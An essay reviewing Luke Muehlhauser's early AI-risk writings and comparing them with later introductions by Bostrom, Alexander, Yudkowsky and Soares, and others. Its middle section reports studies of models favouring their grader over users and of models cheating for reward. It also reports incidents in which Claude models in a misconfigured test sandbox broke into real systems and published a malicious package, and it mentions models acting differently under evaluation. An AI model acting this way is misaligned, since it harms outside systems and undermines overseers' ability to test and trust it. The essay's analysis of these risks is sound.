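Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is the idea that a machine might be able to work out human values if nobody can write them down. Programmers would build an early AI to find out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we hope to be. It would act on the wishes that converge, and these would become the superintelligence's goals.

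The proposal also allows for moral progress. Muehlhauser thinks that if the ancient Greeks had given a superintelligence the most progressive values of their day, the result would have been horrifying. He sees no reason to believe that the twenty-first century has reached the peak of morality.

Muehlhauser admits that humanity's wishes might not converge, and that some people think no method could guarantee a good result. Muehlhauser and Helm also ask whose values should count, whether the machine could carry out the process without doing harm, and how much a slightly wrong extrapolation would matter. The last question is especially awkward for Muehlhauser because, if one missing value can ruin the future, so could one mistake in working out humanity's values.

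Since nobody was ready to build such a machine, his practical advice was about the order of research. "Differential intellectual progress" means putting work that reduces risk ahead of work that increases it, so that the first superhuman AI is a safe one. Muehlhauser thought the opposite was happening, with more people and money going into making AI powerful. In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, he gives examples of the research he wanted:

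- **Self-modification.** How can an agent be sure that rewriting its own decision-making will serve its goals? Löb's theorem, a result in logic, gets in the way. Roughly, a consistent formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true, so an agent that relies on proofs can't fully vouch for a successor that reasons in the same way.
- **Changing concepts.** A machine's goal refers to things in its picture of the world. If it replaces that picture with a better one, the goal may no longer refer to anything.
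- **Learning what people want.** Existing methods were inadequate. People could instead reflect on their preferences for a very long time, perhaps as whole brain emulations, but the research needed for emulation might produce dangerous brain-inspired AI first.
- **Moral uncertainty.** How should a machine act if nobody has settled which values are right before it arrives?

Muehlhauser also wanted research on strategy, such as how to reduce the risk of an arms race. The problems of self-modification and changing concepts are easiest to state for a machine with an explicit goal and decision procedure, but companies don't build today's leading systems that way. Learning what people want has become much easier than he expected.

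### Do machines still take people literally?

Muehlhauser's literalness premise combines two claims. The first is that a machine acts on its actual mechanism and not on its makers' hopes, which is true of any machine. The second, which he wrote in MIRI's FAQ, is that a superintelligence will "act only on precise specifications of rules and values". Language models are good evidence against the second claim. They usually interpret vague everyday requests as the person intended, and a current model asked for help with a burning building would not propose blowing it up.

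In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that this should change minds at MIRI. His post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, grants that MIRI never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. But he says its researchers did expect trouble in getting a usable statement of those values, one that could be used to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. He argues that GPT-4 nearly met this standard, since people could ask it to judge an outcome. He cites a 2017 talk in which Soares described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room after Mickey tells it to fill a cauldron. Soares called the story "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI.

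Yudkowsky replied in the comments that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of human wishes matters because somebody has to get all of it into the machine's preferences, which is a different and harder job than getting it into the machine's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the Outcome Pump essay denying that it was about what an AI could understand.

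Another commenter said that an AI asking GPT-4 what is good is like it phoning a stranger, because neither makes the AI care about the answer. Someone else objected that a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI itself. That is an advantage, but the AI would still have to act on the answer.

Barnett's criticism fits Muehlhauser's book, whatever Yudkowsky meant. In *Value is Complex and Fragile*, Muehlhauser says that a mind unlike ours "wouldn't know what not to do", and that people can't give an AI safe goals because "we don't know what wish to make". Language models have weakened both statements, but they haven't refuted the claim that a machine could know what people want and pursue something else. That claim is enough to support the argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous.

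The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that training on human writing plausibly gives models human-like concepts of helpfulness and honesty early on, but that a model can know what honesty is without being motivated by it.

Carlsmith has also examined how much the case for danger depends on "value fragility", the idea that if two agents have slightly different values, a future intensely optimized for one agent's values will be worth little to the other. He points out that the usual example, a machine that values paperclips, is not slightly different from us. A machine with a slightly odd idea of honesty might behave acceptably unless it pushed that idea to extremes. Fragility is therefore most worrying if superintelligences optimize very hard, and he isn't sure that they all would.

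He also argues that fragility has more to do with what a machine would do after taking over than with whether it would take over. If taking over were very easy, a machine that already had 99% of what it wanted might do it for the remaining 1%. If it were difficult and risky, fragility would matter more to whether a machine tried, because one that saw almost no value in a future run by humans would have more reason to take the risk.

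### Unpredictable goals and feigned good behaviour

Two other claims in MIRI's FAQ have held up better than the one about literalness. Muehlhauser wrote that an AI made with neural networks or reinforcement learning (training by reward) would end up with a hard-to-predict goal. He also warned that an AI with bad goals might pretend to be benevolent while it was weak, which would make safety testing very difficult.

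He didn't pursue the first of these in his scholarly work. Muehlhauser and Helm set aside agents whose only goal is to maximize reward, because they doubted such agents could become superintelligent. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train their leading models, and there is evidence that this training can push models toward seeking reward.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain way of writing code while users or developers preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then calculated:

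grader gap = how often the first copy writes code that way − how often the second copy does

A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that had no safety training, and the gap tended to grow as training went on. In one test of honesty, a model could finish its task only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

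As a check, the researchers measured a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The experiment supports Muehlhauser's claim about unpredictable goals, since the developers did not intend to make a model that put its grader ahead of them. It only partly supports his warning about feigned behaviour, because a model that behaves well in expectation of a good grade may stop when nobody is grading, but it need not have any long-term plan. The method can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaves.

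Anthropic's evidence comes from four accidents that it assessed in September 2026. In each, its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. In the worst case, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, Claude Mythos 5 spent hours trying to create accounts and find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. It then published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

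Accounts and money are the kind of resources Muehlhauser expected a machine to seek whatever its goal was. Here the goal was the task people had set. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, so the incidents are evidence of recklessness, not of feigned good behaviour. The false instructions also make it hard to say how the models would have acted if they had known the truth. The assessment left out a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model also took unauthorized actions in that test.

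Anthropic warns on its Alignment Science Blog that a model may behave differently in an audit if it recognizes that it is being evaluated. This weakens deliberate searches for bad behaviour, but not accidental discoveries of it. Muehlhauser expected safety testing to run into this kind of difficulty, although a model could change its behaviour during a test without planning to gain power later.

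## How the texts teach, compared with later introductions

Six of the 15 chapters in *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* teach the reader how to think. Five of them come before Muehlhauser defines intelligence, and the sixth comes just before he turns to the dangers of AI. In *Not Built to Think About AI*, he explains that he includes them because people make predictable mistakes as soon as they start thinking about the subject. Nobody has met a superhuman machine, for example, so people rely on the ones they have seen in films. *The Terminator* suggests a war that humans might win, because a film in which everyone suddenly dies would be a bad story.

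### Lessons in reasoning

Muehlhauser's standards of rationality are logic, probability theory and decision theory. In *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, he tells the atheists and sceptics who read his old blog that familiar advice such as Occam's razor is a good start but too vague. Logic and probability theory describe how to form true beliefs, and decision theory describes how to get what you want. He defines a cognitive bias as a particular way of violating one of the three.

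None of this requires giving up emotion or intuition. *Why Spock is Not Rational* borrows its examples from a talk by Julia Galef, who ran a nonprofit that taught reasoning. Mr. Spock of *Star Trek* is irrational because he expects emotional aliens to behave logically despite plenty of evidence that they won't. The chapter has nothing to do with AI and reads well on its own. One reader on LessWrong's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page* had shared it on Facebook, and Clearer Thinking (2015), a website about better reasoning, recommended it to people who didn't have 50 minutes for Galef's talk.

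The mathematics is in *The Laws of Thought*. Probability here measures how likely a statement is, given everything else a person believes, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change when new evidence arrives. Muehlhauser leaves the formula to a linked tutorial. One simple form is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the statement is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

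For decisions he uses expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. His example is a parent with an injured leg who could send a young daughter across a freeway for ice cream. The ice cream is worth 40 points and has a 60% chance of arriving. The girl's death is worth −274,000 points and has a 5% chance:

(0.6 × 40) + (0.05 × −274,000) = 24 − 13,700 = −13,676

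A small chance of a terrible outcome outweighs a high chance of a treat. The argument for working on AI risk has the same form, although the book doesn't estimate the probability of catastrophe.

Muehlhauser too quickly dismisses frequentism, the rival theory of probability, which defines a probability by how often something happens over many repeated trials. He calls it wrong and says he will explain the correct theory first, giving the analogy that a child who learns science first will find religion silly. Working statisticians use both approaches, and dismissing one like this is an odd way to teach people to weigh evidence fairly.

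*The Crazy Robot's Rebellion* covers the ways people reason badly. Psychologists told students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had joined antinuclear demonstrations. The students thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

People also show scope insensitivity. In the survey behind Muehlhauser's example, respondents offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. He thinks they picture a single drowning bird and pay according to how it makes them feel. One reader objected that somebody with only $100 to give will offer $100 for any number of birds. That could explain why the offers barely changed, but only if most people had already reached their limit at 2,000 birds.

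Muehlhauser expects anyone serious about the truth to spend thousands of hours on such things. One reader timed a sample of Yudkowsky's LessWrong essays, estimated that the whole set would take just over 60 hours, and wondered if Muehlhauser had meant hundreds.

The remedy Muehlhauser recommends most is to "consider the opposite" by asking why a first judgment might be wrong, which is good advice for reading his own book. He warns that people overestimate the chance of a happy ending that needs several things to go right, and underestimate the chance of disasters that could happen in many ways. But his own argument also needs several things to be true. If each of its four premises about machine intelligence had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, there would be a 41% chance that all four were true. That would still be plenty to worry about, but he sounds much more certain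 in the book.

The last of the six chapters, *Don't Flinch Away*, is about unwelcome conclusions. It tells the story of Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant who held out in the Philippines until 1974 because he didn't believe Japan had surrendered. He found something suspicious in every leaflet, newspaper and letter from relatives, and even in the voices of friends over loudspeakers, and dismissed them all.

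Bayes' theorem shows his mistake. Suppose he had put the odds at 100 to 1 against the war being over, and each message was twice as likely to appear if the war was over as if the enemy was lying. Ten independent messages would have doubled the odds ten times, to about 10 to 1 in favour.

Muehlhauser, quoting Yudkowsky, advises people to leave "a line of retreat". Before weighing the evidence for a frightening claim, they should imagine that it is true and work out what they would do. This is meant to make the claim less frightening and easier to judge. One reader found that it didn't work for an intelligence explosion, because believing in one would bring a moral duty to drop everything else, and so lead to "a life that I enjoy much less". This is a serious difficulty, because the chapter exists to prepare people for that belief.

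Muehlhauser wanted agreement on the laws of thought first because he expected anyone who rejected them to claim that human intelligence "runs on magic", or that machines grow kinder as they grow smarter. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, he told the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that they probably disagreed about which methods of reasoning to use. He may have been right about Goertzel, but this approach makes it too easy to mistake disagreement for bad reasoning. Hanson, for example, had shared a blog about bias with Yudkowsky and still rejected a local intelligence explosion.

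### The convert and his utopia

Muehlhauser also treats his own life as evidence. He thinks readers should know who is trying to persuade them, so he opens Facing the Intelligence Explosion with his loss of faith and his discovery of Good's paragraph, which he says "ran me over like a train". He then imagines a critic saying that as a child he believed in a mission to save humanity before a super-powerful being arrived, that he lost this belief and the sense of purpose that came with it, and that he found a replacement in the Singularity.

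He replies that this charge of fanaticism is "psychologizing" and doesn't address the arguments, though he grants that facts about his psychology have some relevance. He also says that he doesn't recall feeling that Christ's return was imminent, even if his theology committed him to that belief. He admits that parts of the story are true and that he is drawn to "epic" things, such as the film *Avatar*. He also points to close readers of his blog who had thought the Singularity "pretty kooky" and reconsidered when he took it seriously.

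The first reply is the best. The last is weak, because devoted readers are poor judges of whether a writer has been carried away, and in the next chapter Muehlhauser tells them not to take authority too seriously. The charge also exposes a gap in his chapter on flinching, where he worries about people who reject an intelligence explosion because it is frightening but says much less about those who accept it because it gives them a great purpose.

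Muehlhauser returns to *Avatar* in the final chapter, *Engineering Utopia*, where he suggests people could spend a whole lifetime in a simulation of its world. He argues that pain, ageing and death come from human biology and our ignorance of how to change it, so enough intelligence could end them. Machines that build things atom by atom could make food and housing as plentiful as air. Life would still have challenges, since making a video game easier doesn't always make it more fun.

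The chapter gives readers something to hope for after several chapters of danger. It is weak as a forecast because it relies on what physics allows. Muehlhauser's own lesson about Linda also applies, since each vivid detail makes the story more appealing but less likely. A reader asked for a warning that the real outcome would probably be completely different, and Muehlhauser added one. Another reader pointed out that people might take "a life without pain" to mean a life without sad music, and suggested promising an end to *involuntary* suffering.

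Someone else challenged his statement, which is still in the book, that the average human once couldn't expect to live much past thirty. Life expectancy was that low largely because so many children died, and those who reached adulthood could often expect many more years.

### What early readers thought

Readers on the discussion page liked the plain style. One found the chapter on technical rationality less precise than Muehlhauser's more formal article on the same subject, but much easier to read.

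Readers disagreed about the conversion story. One feared that people would take it to mean "I used to have traditional religion. Now I have Singularitarianism!" Another thought a link with atheism would help, since most of the audience were atheists anyway. A third, who was wary of the whole subject, felt a little reassured because Muehlhauser had raised the charge of fanaticism himself. He seems to have been right to include it, at least for readers who already suspected fanaticism.

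When two people asked who the book was for, Muehlhauser said he would try to answer later and that he wished he had more time to test chapters on an audience. Another reader finished the ninth chapter thinking "woah, that's a big deal... but now what?" Muehlhauser replied that the book wasn't finished and that he should probably end each chapter with a hint of the next.

His eventual answer, in *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, was to donate to organisations such as MIRI, his employer, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and to persuade others, especially AI researchers, philanthropists, "smart young people" and people with influence. These were the two options for readers who couldn't do the technical research themselves.

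### Five later introductions

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covers much of the same material at far greater length. The blogger Scott Alexander adapted it for beginners in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). In a later review of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, he called Bostrom's work "unabashedly a weird book" because Bostrom explored outrageous scenarios on the grounds that they might come true.

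AISafety.info, a website founded by the video maker Rob Miles, has a large collection of short answers. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, teaches people in groups, and its AGI Strategy course needs no technical background. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, with answers to further questions and objections on an accompanying website.

| | Muehlhauser | Bostrom | Alexander | AISafety.info | BlueDot | Yudkowsky and Soares |
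|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumed kind of AI** | Mostly programmed machines with explicit goals | Several kinds, including brain emulations | A program with a stated goal | Mostly successors of today's models | Successors of today's models | Large neural networks |
| **Source of bad goals** | Makers leave out part of human values | Human values are hard to specify or instil | The machine takes its goal literally | Training teaches the wrong goal | Faulty training, and people who misuse AI | Training produces drives nobody chose |
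| **Evidence offered** | Thought experiments, psychology, history | Philosophical argument, analogies | Thought experiments, progress in the game of Go | Arguments, research on current models | Assigned readings | Parables, evolution, current models |
| **Timeline** | This century | Uncertain, with surveys | Uncertain, with a survey average of 2040 | Uncertain, with a range of forecasts | Possibly within years | No date, possibly soon |
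| **Preparation asked of the reader** | Six chapters on reasoning (none in the FAQ) | None, but a demanding read | None | None | Days or weeks of reading and discussion | None |
| **Action asked for** | Donate, persuade, do safety research | Research, and building up the field | Research on AI goals | Study, change career, volunteer, donate | Plan a contribution | Press governments for a worldwide halt |

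Only Muehlhauser makes his readers study reasoning before AI. BlueDot asks for more time but devotes it to AI. Nobody has tested whether Muehlhauser's approach persuades more people, but an experiment by Alexander suggests that the choice of introduction may matter less than writers hope.

*AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reports an experiment in which Alexander asked about 3,000 readers of his blog to read either one of four essays on AI risk, including a draft of his FAQ, or an unrelated essay. He assigned the essays by the last digit of each reader's birth date. Their concern about AI rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two thirds of the effect remained a month later. He found no significant difference between the effects of the four AI essays.

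Nearly all these readers had heard of the debate before, and one commenter suspected that some were just being polite to a writer they liked. All four texts were essays, so the experiment can't show whether several chapters on reasoning would have helped.

### Programmed goals and trained ones

Alexander's FAQ still describes the danger much as Muehlhauser did. In its example, a superintelligence programmed to cure cancer as quickly, completely and reliably as possible launches the world's nuclear missiles, because killing everyone would eliminate cancer.

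Alexander improves on Muehlhauser by separating goals that have an end point, such as finding the first hundred digits of pi, from those that don't, such as finding as many digits as possible within a year. A machine with the second goal has a reason to seize a supercomputer two hundred times faster than its own hardware, even if it could find a trillion digits without it. Bostrom had already limited the argument about instrumental goals in a similar way.

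He also gives a numerical example of the feedback loop. An AI makes a breakthrough after nine days, and each breakthrough makes it 10% faster. The waiting times are then 9 days, 8.2 days, 7.4 days and so on, which add up to 99 days, so an AI that started on 1 January would make an unlimited number of breakthroughs by about 10 April. Alexander's own dates are somewhat earlier. He accepts that physical limits would stop the process at some point. The calculation shows how sudden such a process could be, but it assumes that the gains never shrink, whereas Eurisko's gains did shrink.

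Yudkowsky and Soares start with how companies now build AI. Engineers adjust the billions of numbers in a neural network until it performs well, and the network may end up with drives they never intended. Muehlhauser's FAQ mentions this danger, but Yudkowsky and Soares make it central, so their case doesn't depend on machines taking instructions literally.

One of their online answers, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, warns against dividing minds into the humanlike inside and the stereotypically mechanical. A chess program is neither, because it doesn't think like a person but does look for winning moves, some of which seem inspired to human players. Muehlhauser warned his readers about the humanlike robots in films, but the literal-minded machine in his own texts was close to the mechanical stereotype.

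### From funding research to stopping AI

The largest change is in what the writers want people to do. Muehlhauser wanted safety research to succeed before research on more powerful AI did, so he asked for money and people to speed up the safety work. He raised slowing the other research only as a question about which technologies should lose funding.

At that time Yudkowsky didn't expect laws to help much either. In an interview with the journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI "for very long on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". Given a free choice, he would have chosen a research project on an island, with pay matching the top hedge funds, where scientists could work without publishing dangerous results.

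By 2024 MIRI still saw the race that Muehlhauser had described between safety research and progress toward smarter-than-human AI, but it had decided that safety research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It began working for an international agreement to halt that progress. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asks the public to support such an agreement.

Yudkowsky's old objection is somewhat weaker now, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments could monitor more easily than ordinary computers. But MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit or restrict research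 into more efficient training methods. Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict that research too.

A halt also requires governments to cooperate before the harm is obvious. One of Muehlhauser's readers called even his milder plan hopeless because people had handled the slow, visible harms of energy production so badly. That doubt applies at least as strongly to a worldwide ban.

### Is it all or nothing?

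Muehlhauser compares humanity to a boulder on a mountain peak that must soon roll down one side or another. He says "humanity wins" if safety research wins the race and loses if it doesn't. He mentions a permanent world dictatorship as another possible outcome but thinks it unlikely.

In a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse dispute this "all or nothing" view. They argue that even if AI systems do what their owners want, a few people could use them to seize power. Countries could also race to claim resources in space, and societies would have to decide what rights digital beings should have. Alexander had already noted in 2016 that a superintelligence obedient to the head of Google would give one person a lot of power. Muehlhauser had a partial answer in coherent extrapolated volition, since an AI that acted for all of humanity wouldn't serve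 a single owner. But this would help only if the AI's builders chose to give up control of it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry mainly about speed. They estimate that the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that each unit of it does about ten times as much work as a year earlier, so AI's total research effort grows about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. If this continues until AI matches human researchers, they expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

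People and institutions would not speed up to match. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want some of the work done in advance, such as spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, building AI tools that help groups make decisions, and drafting laws for digital beings and for property in space.

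In an online discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one reader objected that most of these problems arise only if humans stay in control of superintelligence, which the reader thought very unlikely. The reader wanted a global moratorium first. This objection is a good reason to put off the question of who owns what in space, but a worse reason to ignore new weapons or a seizure of power, because people could use AI for either before anyone builds a superintelligence.
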